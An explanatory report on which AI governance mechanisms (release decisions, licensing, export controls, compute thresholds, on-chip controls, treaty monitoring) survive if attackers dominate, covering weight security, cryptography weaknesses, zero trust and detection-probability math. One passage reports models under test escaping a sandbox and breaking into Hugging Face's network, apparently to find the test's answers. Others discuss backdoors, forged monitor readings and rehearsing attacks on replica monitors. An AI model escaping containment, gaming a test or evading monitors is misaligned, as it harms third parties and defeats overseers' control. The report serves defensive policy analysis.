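# AI governance mechanisms that remain workable if cyber offense dominates

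## Which parts of AI governance depend on secure computers?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, export rules and company policies that governments and developers use to try to limit harm from AI. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly every governance tool relies on computers. For example, a developer may keep a dangerous model on its own servers, a data center may log how much processing a customer used, or a chip may sign a statement about its own location. If skilled attackers can usually break into such machines, some of these tools will stop working, while others will work much as before.

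### What goes into a model and what comes out

The main inputs to a frontier model are chips, data, know-how and people. The chips provide compute, the processing power to train and run models. Engineers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The know-how consists of algorithmic insights, which are methods for training or running a better model with the same compute. Part of this know-how exists only in researchers' heads.

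Training turns these ingredients into weights. The computers repeatedly run the model on the data, measure its errors and slightly adjust its numbers. The final numbers are the weights. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The weights are a large file, terabytes in size, but anyone who copies it can run the model.

Running a stolen AI model costs far less than developing one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but a thief still pays for inference while avoiding the cost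 of the training run, the data and the research.

Securing a model's weights does not protect the know-how used to build it or stop others from training on its outputs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 companion report, describes know-how spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people, some of it small enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI that China-based companies practise distillation on American models. Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them, which does not require stealing any files.

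### What a break-in can do

Cyber offense dominates when, for most of the defended systems that matter, a capable attacker's cost of breaking in (C) is less than the value of the contents to that attacker (V). C varies by attacker. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools and access pays far less for one more operation than the full price of developing them. V is plainly large in AI. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI that March. A company's valuation is not the value of its weights to a thief, but a small fraction of that sum would cover a very expensive operation.

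Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* quotes the US standards agency NIST, which defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. Engineers usually group these harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality cannot be restored after a leak, because nobody can take back a copied file. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model of its day that had leaked permanently.

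Integrity fails when someone alters a record, a monitor or the model itself. An altered log may show only half the computing that was done, and an altered model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. These changes can go unnoticed for a long time.

Availability fails when an attacker shuts a system down. The owner notices at once and can often repair it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) observes that cyber operations have rarely had broad and sustained strategic effects, partly because attackers could not predict the results or assemble enough experts, but AI agents may change that.

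In AI governance, the attacker is sometimes the machine's owner. Verification involves a prover, whose compliance is in question, and a verifier, who checks it. The prover keeps the equipment in its own building and has months to try to tamper with it, so a monitor that is secure against every outsider can still send the verifier false readings.

The effects also depend on who holds the offensive advantage and for how long. If attackers find flaws faster than owners can repair them for a year or two before defenders catch up, operators can then audit their monitors and return them to service, but they cannot recover weights that leaked in the meantime. If only the leading states hold the advantage, domestic regulation survives fairly well, because an ordinary company cannot deceive a competent regulator with forged data. Agreements between those states, however, can no longer rely on secure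 computers. If the advantage extends to criminal groups and minor states, it undermines domestic rules too. It is not yet known which of these cases will apply in the coming years.

### How well developers protect their weights

Most of the field still describes the security of model weights in terms from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attacker it should stop. The scale draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and on a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to military takeover.

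| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 (against OC1) | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | No set number |
| SL2 (against OC2) | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | No set number |
| SL3 (against OC3) | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 (against OC4) | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 (against OC5) | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

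RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading developers broadly at SL3, around the middle of the scale, in mid-2026. A few measures were closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns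 Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same story as putting them below SL3. Under either account, the companies cannot count on stopping a government's hackers. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, considers most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals too.

Work on SL5 has started. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is designed to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) calls for public investment in protections that no single company can justify commercially.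 Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations, as the paper discloses. Nothing in this record suggests that a developer could stop a determined leading state from stealing its model weights before 2028.

RAND's security levels cover only theft. Companies at SL3 may differ in how well they keep intruders from tampering with their training data or logs, so *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes separate SL4 and SL5 protections against backdoors and secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve someone other than the model's legitimate owner).

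### What each governance tool needs

The simplest mechanism is the release decision, in which a developer, or a government with the power to overrule it, withholds a model or offers it only to vetted users. This depends above all on confidentiality. In April 2026 Anthropic opened its model Mythos Preview to a limited group, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that unauthorized users reached it the same day through a contractor's access. A developer can cut off that kind of access, but not a copy of the weights running on someone else's chips. Integrity also matters, because a backdoor that stays inactive during safety tests gives the decision a false basis, whereas an outage only causes delay.

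Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or deploys a powerful model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) outlines a similar scheme for the United States, in which developers register their models, assess themselves, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. Audits and incident reports follow, and the regulator can suspend operations. Most of these steps depend on records that nobody has tampered with. If a developer falsifies its test results, or an intruder edits the regulator's database, the license no longer matches the model that is running. But the scheme also includes in-person inspections and whistleblower reports, neither of which has to pass through the developer's computers. Stolen weights undermine licensing in a different way, because the thief never applies for a license and the regulator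 can't act against him unless it can find his hardware.

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. Hackers cannot copy a chip over a network, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that these controls still rely on several digital assumptions: that authorities can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing in the cloud. The controls do not provide these abilities themselves. In practice, the checks rely on invoices, customer identities and login records, so forged records widen existing gaps. Theft of model weights also weakens export controls, because a country with too few chips to train a frontier model may have plenty to run one.

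A compute threshold attaches duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of processing. The EU's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, reaching it takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 10,000 chips running for about 29 days. A developer that trains on those chips for 35 days can escape the duties by reporting 25. Ansari notes that the EU rule and a US reporting order, revoked in January 2025, both relied on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the integrity of those figures. The 10,000 chips, their building and their power supply are much harder to falsify than the training log. The threshold also doesn't apply to someone who steals finished weights, because the thief does no training.

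On-chip controls would move the check into the hardware. A chip could count its own operations, stop at a licensed limit, or issue an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity, location, software or activity. On-chip controls are the most exposed of the six tools because every such scheme has a root of trust, a component or key on which all the other checks depend. Anyone who obtains the secret signing key can forge statements that the verifier can't distinguish from real ones, so a single leak makes every attestation that relies on that key untrustworthy.

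Ansari compares three designs for metering a chip's work:

- The cheapest would reuse the performance counters already on Nvidia's H100 chips. Engineers built those for debugging, and the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, can reach them, so this design is the weakest against a hostile owner.
- Another puts a guard processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure.
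- The last scatters thousands of small license-checking blocks across the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each block exposed.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Remote licensing would also make availability more important, since an attacker who could block or revoke licenses might switch off another country's computing.

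Treaty monitoring depends most on secure computers, because each side suspects the other of cheating and both may have first-rate hackers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, favors monitoring compute because inspectors can detect and count it and suppliers can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Monitoring requires integrity, so that the readings are true, and confidentiality, because a state will refuse monitoring that exposes its other secrets. One candidate is confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run agreed code on inputs that neither shows the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would hold against all state-level attackers. Expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Availability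 also matters, because when a sensor stops reporting, the verifier must decide whether to treat it as a fault or a violation.

| Tool | If secrets leak | If records or monitors are false | If systems go down | What rests on objects, places or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Fails: copies run beyond the developer's control | Tests may describe a different model | Delay | Little, once a copy is out |
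| Licensing | Thieves operate without a license | The license covers something other than what runs | Applications and reports stall | Inspections, whistleblowers |
| Export controls | Stolen weights reduce the need for training chips | Diversion and cloud rental go unseen | License processing stalls | Chips and chipmaking machines |
| Compute thresholds | Thieves never train, so no duty applies | Fails: the reported figure means nothing | Gaps in the count | Buildings, power supply, number of chips |
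| On-chip controls | Fails if signing keys leak | Fails | Chips may stop, or run unmetered | The chip and its enclosure |
| Treaty monitoring | States lose secrets or refuse access | Fails where it relies on remote readings | Silence is ambiguous | Inspectors, sites, number of chips |

The last column matters most if attackers keep the upper hand. A release decision works only while the weights stay secret, and an attestation works only while its key does. A single leak is enough to defeat either one, and a leak of weights can't be undone. Governance can also rely on chip factories, data centers, and engineers who are willing to testify, none of which depend on a secret that hackers could copy. These have other weaknesses: smugglers move chips, owners hide sites, employers intimidate staff, and the files describing all of them are stored on computers. But anyone evading these mechanisms has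 to act in the physical world, usually with other people's help, and has to do so again for every chip and every site.

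## How strong is the evidence that attackers will keep the advantage?

Governments can rely less on factories, buildings and witnesses if defenders can soon make computers safe. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let intruders in) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Both attackers and defenders can run these models. A year before there was much to measure, Lohn (2025) examined nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn found no single answer, since AI strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged.

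### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, called Project Glasswing, let large American companies search their own products and open-source software for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured how much faster vulnerability disclosures grew at 13 of these companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, than at 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The study covered October 2025 to September 2026. The difference is due to Mythos only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups in the months before the launch, and no effect when he repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier.

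Before the launch, a Glasswing firm published about 29 vulnerabilities a month. Access raised that by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Adding Russian firms to the comparison didn't change the result, but they contributed only 10 vulnerabilities, so this is a very weak check. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from outside China, but that comparison ends in May, before most of the rise.

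The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, though Mosk could only measure flaws that they had both fixed and disclosed. His estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Many known flaws may still be unfixed.

Attackers did not rush to use the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share later fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Rough arithmetic suggests that most of the fall came from the increase in published flaws. Thirteen firms publishing 29 flaws each make 377 a month, and 1.4% of that is about five. If the firms publish another 470 flaws and nobody attacks them, the same five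 make up 0.6% of the total. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established, and his counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

Defenders in the study also had a head start, because attackers did not have Mythos. The results therefore can't predict what happens once attackers have something comparable.

Mosk's data tells us even less about states. The catalogs he used give the date when exploitation became publicly known, which may be long after it began. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first public evidence came a median of 175 days after publication, while for Glasswing products the median was the same day. Mosk concludes that observers notice attacks on Chinese products later, not that there are fewer of them. If a state uses a secret flaw against only a few targets, the flaw may never enter the catalogs. China requires companies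 to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the Chinese state either passes new flaws to developers or keeps them for its own operations. Any flaw it keeps will be missing from Mosk's data until somebody catches it in use.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that the search for flaws will eventually favor defenders. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't also found. When the search depended on scarce human experts, each side covered a small part of the code and they seldom found the same flaws, so most of the flaws attackers found remained usable. AI makes it practical to search nearly all the code, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers will have none left to use.

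As both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers may benefit before defenders do. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides search independently. If each finds 10% of them, attackers find 100, defenders have also found 10 of those, and 90 remain usable. If each finds 50%, the number of usable flaws rises to 250, and it falls back to 90 only when each finds 90%. In practice, two people running the same model will find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Chauvin guesses that Mythos and earlier tools have already found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed.

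He expects a bad 2026 and 2027 because users are slow to patch. A patch fixes a flaw but also reveals it to anyone who compares the old and new versions, so users are exposed from the day it is released until they install it. IAPS cites a survey of organizations running industrial equipment in which only 15% patched at least monthly. It also cites data in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The data exaggerate the drop, because they can't yet include late exploitation of flaws disclosed this year, but attackers have very likely become faster.

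Chauvin thinks attackers gain most from AI in exploiting vulnerabilities. In 2025 companies and researchers disclosed around 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 flaws to its list of those under attack. He attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time, and AI gives them more of it. He also expects AI to keep helping intruders move through live networks, even after new flaws become scarce.

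Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI is much better at detection, which defenders rely on, than at deception, which attackers rely on. Automation lets attackers do more, but it makes them easier to catch when they attack well-defended targets. As evidence, he cites a 2025 Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tasks, but which succeeded against only a few of its roughly 30 targets. On this view, AI helps criminals attack weak targets and is least useful to states attacking strong ones.

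Maschmeyer's argument depends on three conditions: both sides adopt AI, defenders patch promptly, and the technology keeps developing in the same direction. The patching condition already looks doubtful. His claim that models struggle with original exploits also now looks weak. He published a day after Anthropic announced Mythos and does not discuss it. In a British government test, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not refute his point about detection.

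In 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a real network that had people defending it. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, by the security technologist Schneier, reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and entered the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This adds a difficult kind of attacker for governance to deal with, one that starts inside the developer's own systems and may be the model its security is meant to contain.

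Hugging Face then could not use the leading American models to analyze the attack, because their developers restrict cybersecurity work, so it used a Chinese model instead. Schneier concludes that all attempts to control AI, including chip export controls, are futile. I don't think one failed sandbox is enough evidence for such a broad conclusion.

 Nothing in the episode tested whether a country can obtain chips or hide a data center.

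In an earlier essay, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan sort systems by how easily their owners can check and patch them. They expect defenders to win "eventually, probably" on phones, browsers and major internet services, which get updates quickly. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are much harder to update, and for these they foresee a few years of constant hacks. A developer's servers can be updated quickly, as browsers are, but a monitor sealed inside a rival country's data center is closer to a transformer, since both governments would have to approve every change to its software.

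### Weaknesses in cryptography

A patch can repair a faulty program, but in late 2026 AI companies also found weaknesses in the mathematics on which secure programs rely. Attestation depends on this mathematics because a chip signs each statement with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with a matching public key. The scheme works only if nobody can feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone. A verifier can cancel a stolen private key, but someone who breaks the signature algorithm can impersonate every device that uses it without access to any of them, and new keys of the same kind won't help. They could also forge a log and backdate it.

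Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people soon conflated two separate sets of findings that had come out within days of each other.

On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices underlie ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. Both are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, its running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n when the number of structured components is fixed. Here n is the size of each component. For very large n, this running time is far shorter than experts had expected.

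The standards keep n at 256 rather than making it very large, and gain security by adding components, which also increases the computation the new attack needs. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best older attacks need, so the results do not break the standards. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in them, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organizations already using them to do nothing for now. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows yet whether an improved version would threaten the standards.

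The unpublished findings are more worrying for attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards and to remove several older methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken those methods. Since no official statement names the weak algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether the keys inside AI chips are at risk.

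Replacing older signature schemes would take time. Ryan notes that ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software and certificate signing, so most signatures still rely on older mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, while a US executive order gives important government systems until 2031 to change their digital signatures. Chips may take even longer. The NSA warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could need costly replacement. New designs could follow CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. If a verifier requires a valid signature from each of two unrelated schemes, a forger has to break both.

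### Software with proofs

The most promising news for defenders came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, used to take experts years and was therefore impractical for most software.

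The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail, and a proof checker verified the result. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Because a proof covers every input within its limits, not just those a fuzz test tries, an attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching those inputs again. This puts defenders in a stronger position than Chauvin's, who find flaws one at a time.

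But the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified entry points, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a program may give a confidential file to the wrong user without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

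A broader proof would still need someone to specify the right behavior. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct found that most of the human work went into checking that the formal statements meant what the engineers intended, and no proof can guarantee that they do. Verified programs can also depend on flawed software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory flaw in the supporting software it ran on. Proofs about code also can't stop a data center's owner from opening the chip or an employee from selling his password.

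### Different assumptions for firms and treaties

The evidence best supports a temporary and uneven offensive advantage. Companies that write their own software, have access to strong models and can push out updates are already removing flaws faster. Hospitals, utilities and owners of old equipment probably face several bad years. The evidence doesn't show that attackers will dominate everywhere permanently, and proofs give some reason to expect the opposite for small, well-specified programs. The public record can't settle whether a leading state can still get into almost any target it cares about, because such a state has strong reasons to keep its successes secret.

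A regulator supervising an ordinary firm can tolerate this uncertainty, because the firm can rarely forge a consistent set of records and the regulator can demand originals, question staff and impose penalties. Digital reports with regular spot checks should catch most cheating.

Under a treaty between leading states, an attacker can concentrate on one monitor for years. IAPS expects countries with enough compute to search a target's particular software for flaws on demand instead of relying on a stockpile of known flaws. More compute also improves attacks. In British government tests, raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. Countries that sign a treaty about frontier AI will have plenty of compute, and the monitors will be in their own buildings.

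Mistakes are also more harmful under a treaty than in domestic regulation. A regulator who trusts a bad log may miss one company's violation for some months, but a government that trusts a rival's false readings could learn of a secret training program only after it has finished. Negotiators should therefore assume that each side can falsify the readings from any computer it possesses, even if defenders are winning elsewhere. Verified software and post-quantum signatures are still useful because they make cheating harder, but the treaty also needs other evidence that would expose a false reading.

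## What does it mean to govern on the assumption of breach?

Companies have faced a similar problem in their own networks. For decades they relied on a perimeter firewall to keep strangers out. Anyone who had logged in could reach much of what lay behind it, so an intruder who got through could move easily from machine to machine. Security engineers now plan for an intruder who is already inside, which they call assuming breach. They also build networks in which a request must be verified even if it comes from inside, which they call zero trust.

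### Security without a trusted inside

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, gives the standard account. The idea is older than the term "zero trust". The US Defense Department had already worked on a design called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the network's edge. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicized the limits of relying on one fixed defense around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term while at the research firm Forrester.

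Rose and colleagues compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone near the gates is then trusted. A zero-trust designer shrinks the trusted area as far as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each protected resource. Software at the checkpoint checks who is making the request, which device they are using, and whether that device is in good order. It then grants only the access the task requires, for that session, and access to one resource does not give access to another.

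NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) describes how a zero trust network would handle three kinds of intrusion. A thief who has an employee's password but uses his own laptop can't get in, because the laptop isn't authorized. A thief who takes over the employee's computer passes both the password and device checks, but he can reach only what that employee's job requires. Network segmentation slows him down, and the logs give defenders a chance to notice him. If malicious code arrives inside a trusted product, a rule that blocks all connections except approved ones will probably stop it from contacting its controller. In the last two cases the break-in succeeds, but the design limits the damage. The NSA also tells defenders to prepare for rapid damage assessment and recovery. It offers these cases as illustrations and does not measure how much damage the design prevents.

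### Few secrets, easily replaced

Assuming breach also means assuming that the attacker has read the plans. In 1883 the linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that cryptographers now take this to mean that security must rest on the key alone, and that they should treat everything else as public. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that were easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from these two principles that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

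An inspection scheme that works only while the prover doesn't know where the sensors are will fail once a plan leaks. If the verifier instead publishes the position of every sensor and draws the inspection sites by lot each morning, the only secret is that day's list, and stealing it reveals nothing about the next day's. Model weights are a bad secret by this standard because they stay valuable for months or years and their owner can't replace them after a leak. A signing key built permanently into a chip is nearly as bad.

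Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes another advantage of openness. If a design does not depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and skeptical users can check for themselves that it works. This matters even more between rival governments, since neither has reason to accept a monitor it can't examine.

### Rules for regulators and treaties

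Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles included several that zero trust later adopted, such as checking every access and granting the least privilege a job requires. The table extends these ideas from computer networks to institutions.

| Principle in computer security | Possible rule for AI governance |
|---|---|
| Check every request | An old license or a clean inspection does not cover a new training run |
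| Grant the least privilege | An inspector who counts chips gets no access to weights or code |
| Divide the network into segments | No single database lists every site, chip and informant |
| Deny by default | A missing report counts against the operator until someone explains it |
| Log everything | Several parties hold copies of the evidence, at least one of them out of the prover's reach |
| Require two keys | No official can delete a record or approve a model alone |
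| Share as few mechanisms as possible | No single monitor's failure ends the regime |
| Plan for recovery | The parties agree in advance how to check compliance while a monitor is down |

Logs are useful only if the intruder can't tamper with them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can erase the traces of his break-in, because unlike a burglar he usually causes no physical damage. If the prover, the verifier and a third country each receive a copy of every record as it is made, a forger has to alter three archives. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a verifier can re-examine stored evidence with newer software, so a forger must also guess what future analysts will look for. The prospect of later detection deters less when the cheat expects to profit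 within months and the better software is years away.

The rule about shared mechanisms is easy to break by accident. An export control office, a licensing regulator and a team of treaty inspectors are not separate checks if they all consult the same registry of chips, because an intruder who edits that registry misleads all three. Similarly, Cankaya's design has rival parties compare the outputs of their own computers, but the comparison is worth little if the computers share a vulnerability. The computers therefore need parts from separate suppliers and as little common code as possible.

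When the default is to deny, a monitor that stops reporting counts against the operator, so an attacker can put a compliant data center under suspicion by disabling its monitor. The recovery plan therefore has to include a slower check that doesn't use the broken equipment, such as sending people to count the chips and read the electricity meter.

Some of the assumptions behind a regime will stop being true without anyone noticing. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that this has happened to cybersecurity, which long relied on sophisticated attacks staying expensive. Nguyen proposes that companies keep a written register of the security assumptions behind their AI systems and review it every year. A treaty body could do the same. One entry might read "nobody can forge this chip's signature", with the name of the person responsible for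 checking whether that is still true.

### The cheat who must stay hidden

Nguyen repeats defenders' familiar complaint that attackers need only one way in, while defenders must close them all. Under an agreement, the advantage can shift to defenders if the cheater cares about being discovered.

Cryptographers had long studied two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the agreed steps but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may do anything at all. Protection against malicious parties is stronger but slower, often too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defined a party in between. A covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way available, but weighs the gain against the risk of discovery. Aumann and Lindell argue that this describes much of business, politics and diplomacy, where discovery brings embarrassment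 and loss of reputation. Their mathematics does not depend on this judgment about how people behave.

They measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy lets it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. In one of their protocols, the sender prepares ten scrambled copies of an agreed program, and the receiver picks nine at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and uses the tenth. A sender who has doctored one copy escapes detection only if the receiver leaves that copy closed, so ε is about 9/10. This method is far more efficient than making it impossible to doctor a copy.

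The factor has to be conditional on cheating because, as Aumann and Lindell explain in an earlier conference version, a party that cheats only 1% of the time can't be caught more than 1% of the time. A verifier that has found nothing for ten years therefore can't conclude that its checks work. It could test them by planting fake violations and seeing how many its inspectors catch. The definition also forbids accusing an honest party, which is hard for real monitors to guarantee because equipment malfunctions.

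Cankaya applies the model to a treaty between states with the best hackers in the world. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to a government, and discovery would bring a penalty of 100 in sanctions and lost trust. A detection chance above 10% is then enough to deter the run. With a penalty of 15, the chance must exceed about 67%, and with a penalty below 10, even certain detection won't deter it. These thresholds are gain ÷ penalty, which assumes the government keeps the gain after discovery. If inspectors can take the gain away, for instance by stopping the run before it finishes, the threshold becomes gain ÷ (gain + penalty). For a penalty of 15, it falls from 67% to 40%.

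Repetition helps whichever side needs to succeed only once. An attacker with a 5% chance of stealing the weights on each attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. A prover who must fool a monitor every day for 60 days, with a 5% chance of detection each day, has the same 95% chance of being caught. Cankaya calls the prover's situation an inversion of the fortress problem, in which the defender must hold every wall.

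A cheating state can improve these odds by practicing. Cankaya concedes that it could build a replica of the monitoring equipment, test attacks on it in secret, and use only those that work reliably. The 60 days are then no longer independent, because an attack that works on the first day will probably work on the last. Cankaya answers that the state still has to defeat every layer at the same time, on every attempt. This is plausible if the layers differ greatly, but it has not been tested, and Cankaya describes the draft's threat model as under-developed and asks security experts to correct it.

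### How much to check

A verifier can't examine every record from a large data center, but it can examine a random sample. If a share p of the records shows a violation and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 1 record in 10,000 shows a violation. A random sample of 10,000 records has a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so the verifier needs no larger sample for a data center that produces a trillion records than for one that produces a billion. If the violation is bigger and shows up in 1 record in 100, a sample of just 300 has a 95% chance of finding it. The prover must hand over its records, or commit to them in a form it can't later change, before it learns which ones the verifier will pick.

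The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes a violation when it sees one. If it recognizes only one in five, independently each time, the 50,000 samples give a 63% chance of detection, the same as 10,000 perfect checks. Correlated failures are worse. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the verifier's test works at all against the cheat's method of forgery, the chance of detection stays below 20%, however many records the verifier samples.

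Sampling works best against violations that leave many traces, such as a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. It is nearly useless against a single event. If someone copies out the weights once, leaving one record among a billion, a sample of 50,000 records has a 0.005% chance of including it. Sampling also can't reveal anything about an undeclared site, because the site provides no records.

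Other kinds of evidence can cover some of these gaps. For example, verification could combine signed reports from the chips, the data center's own logs, and visits by inspectors. If each check detects half of all violations, independently of the others, a violation escapes all three with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so together they detect 87.5%.

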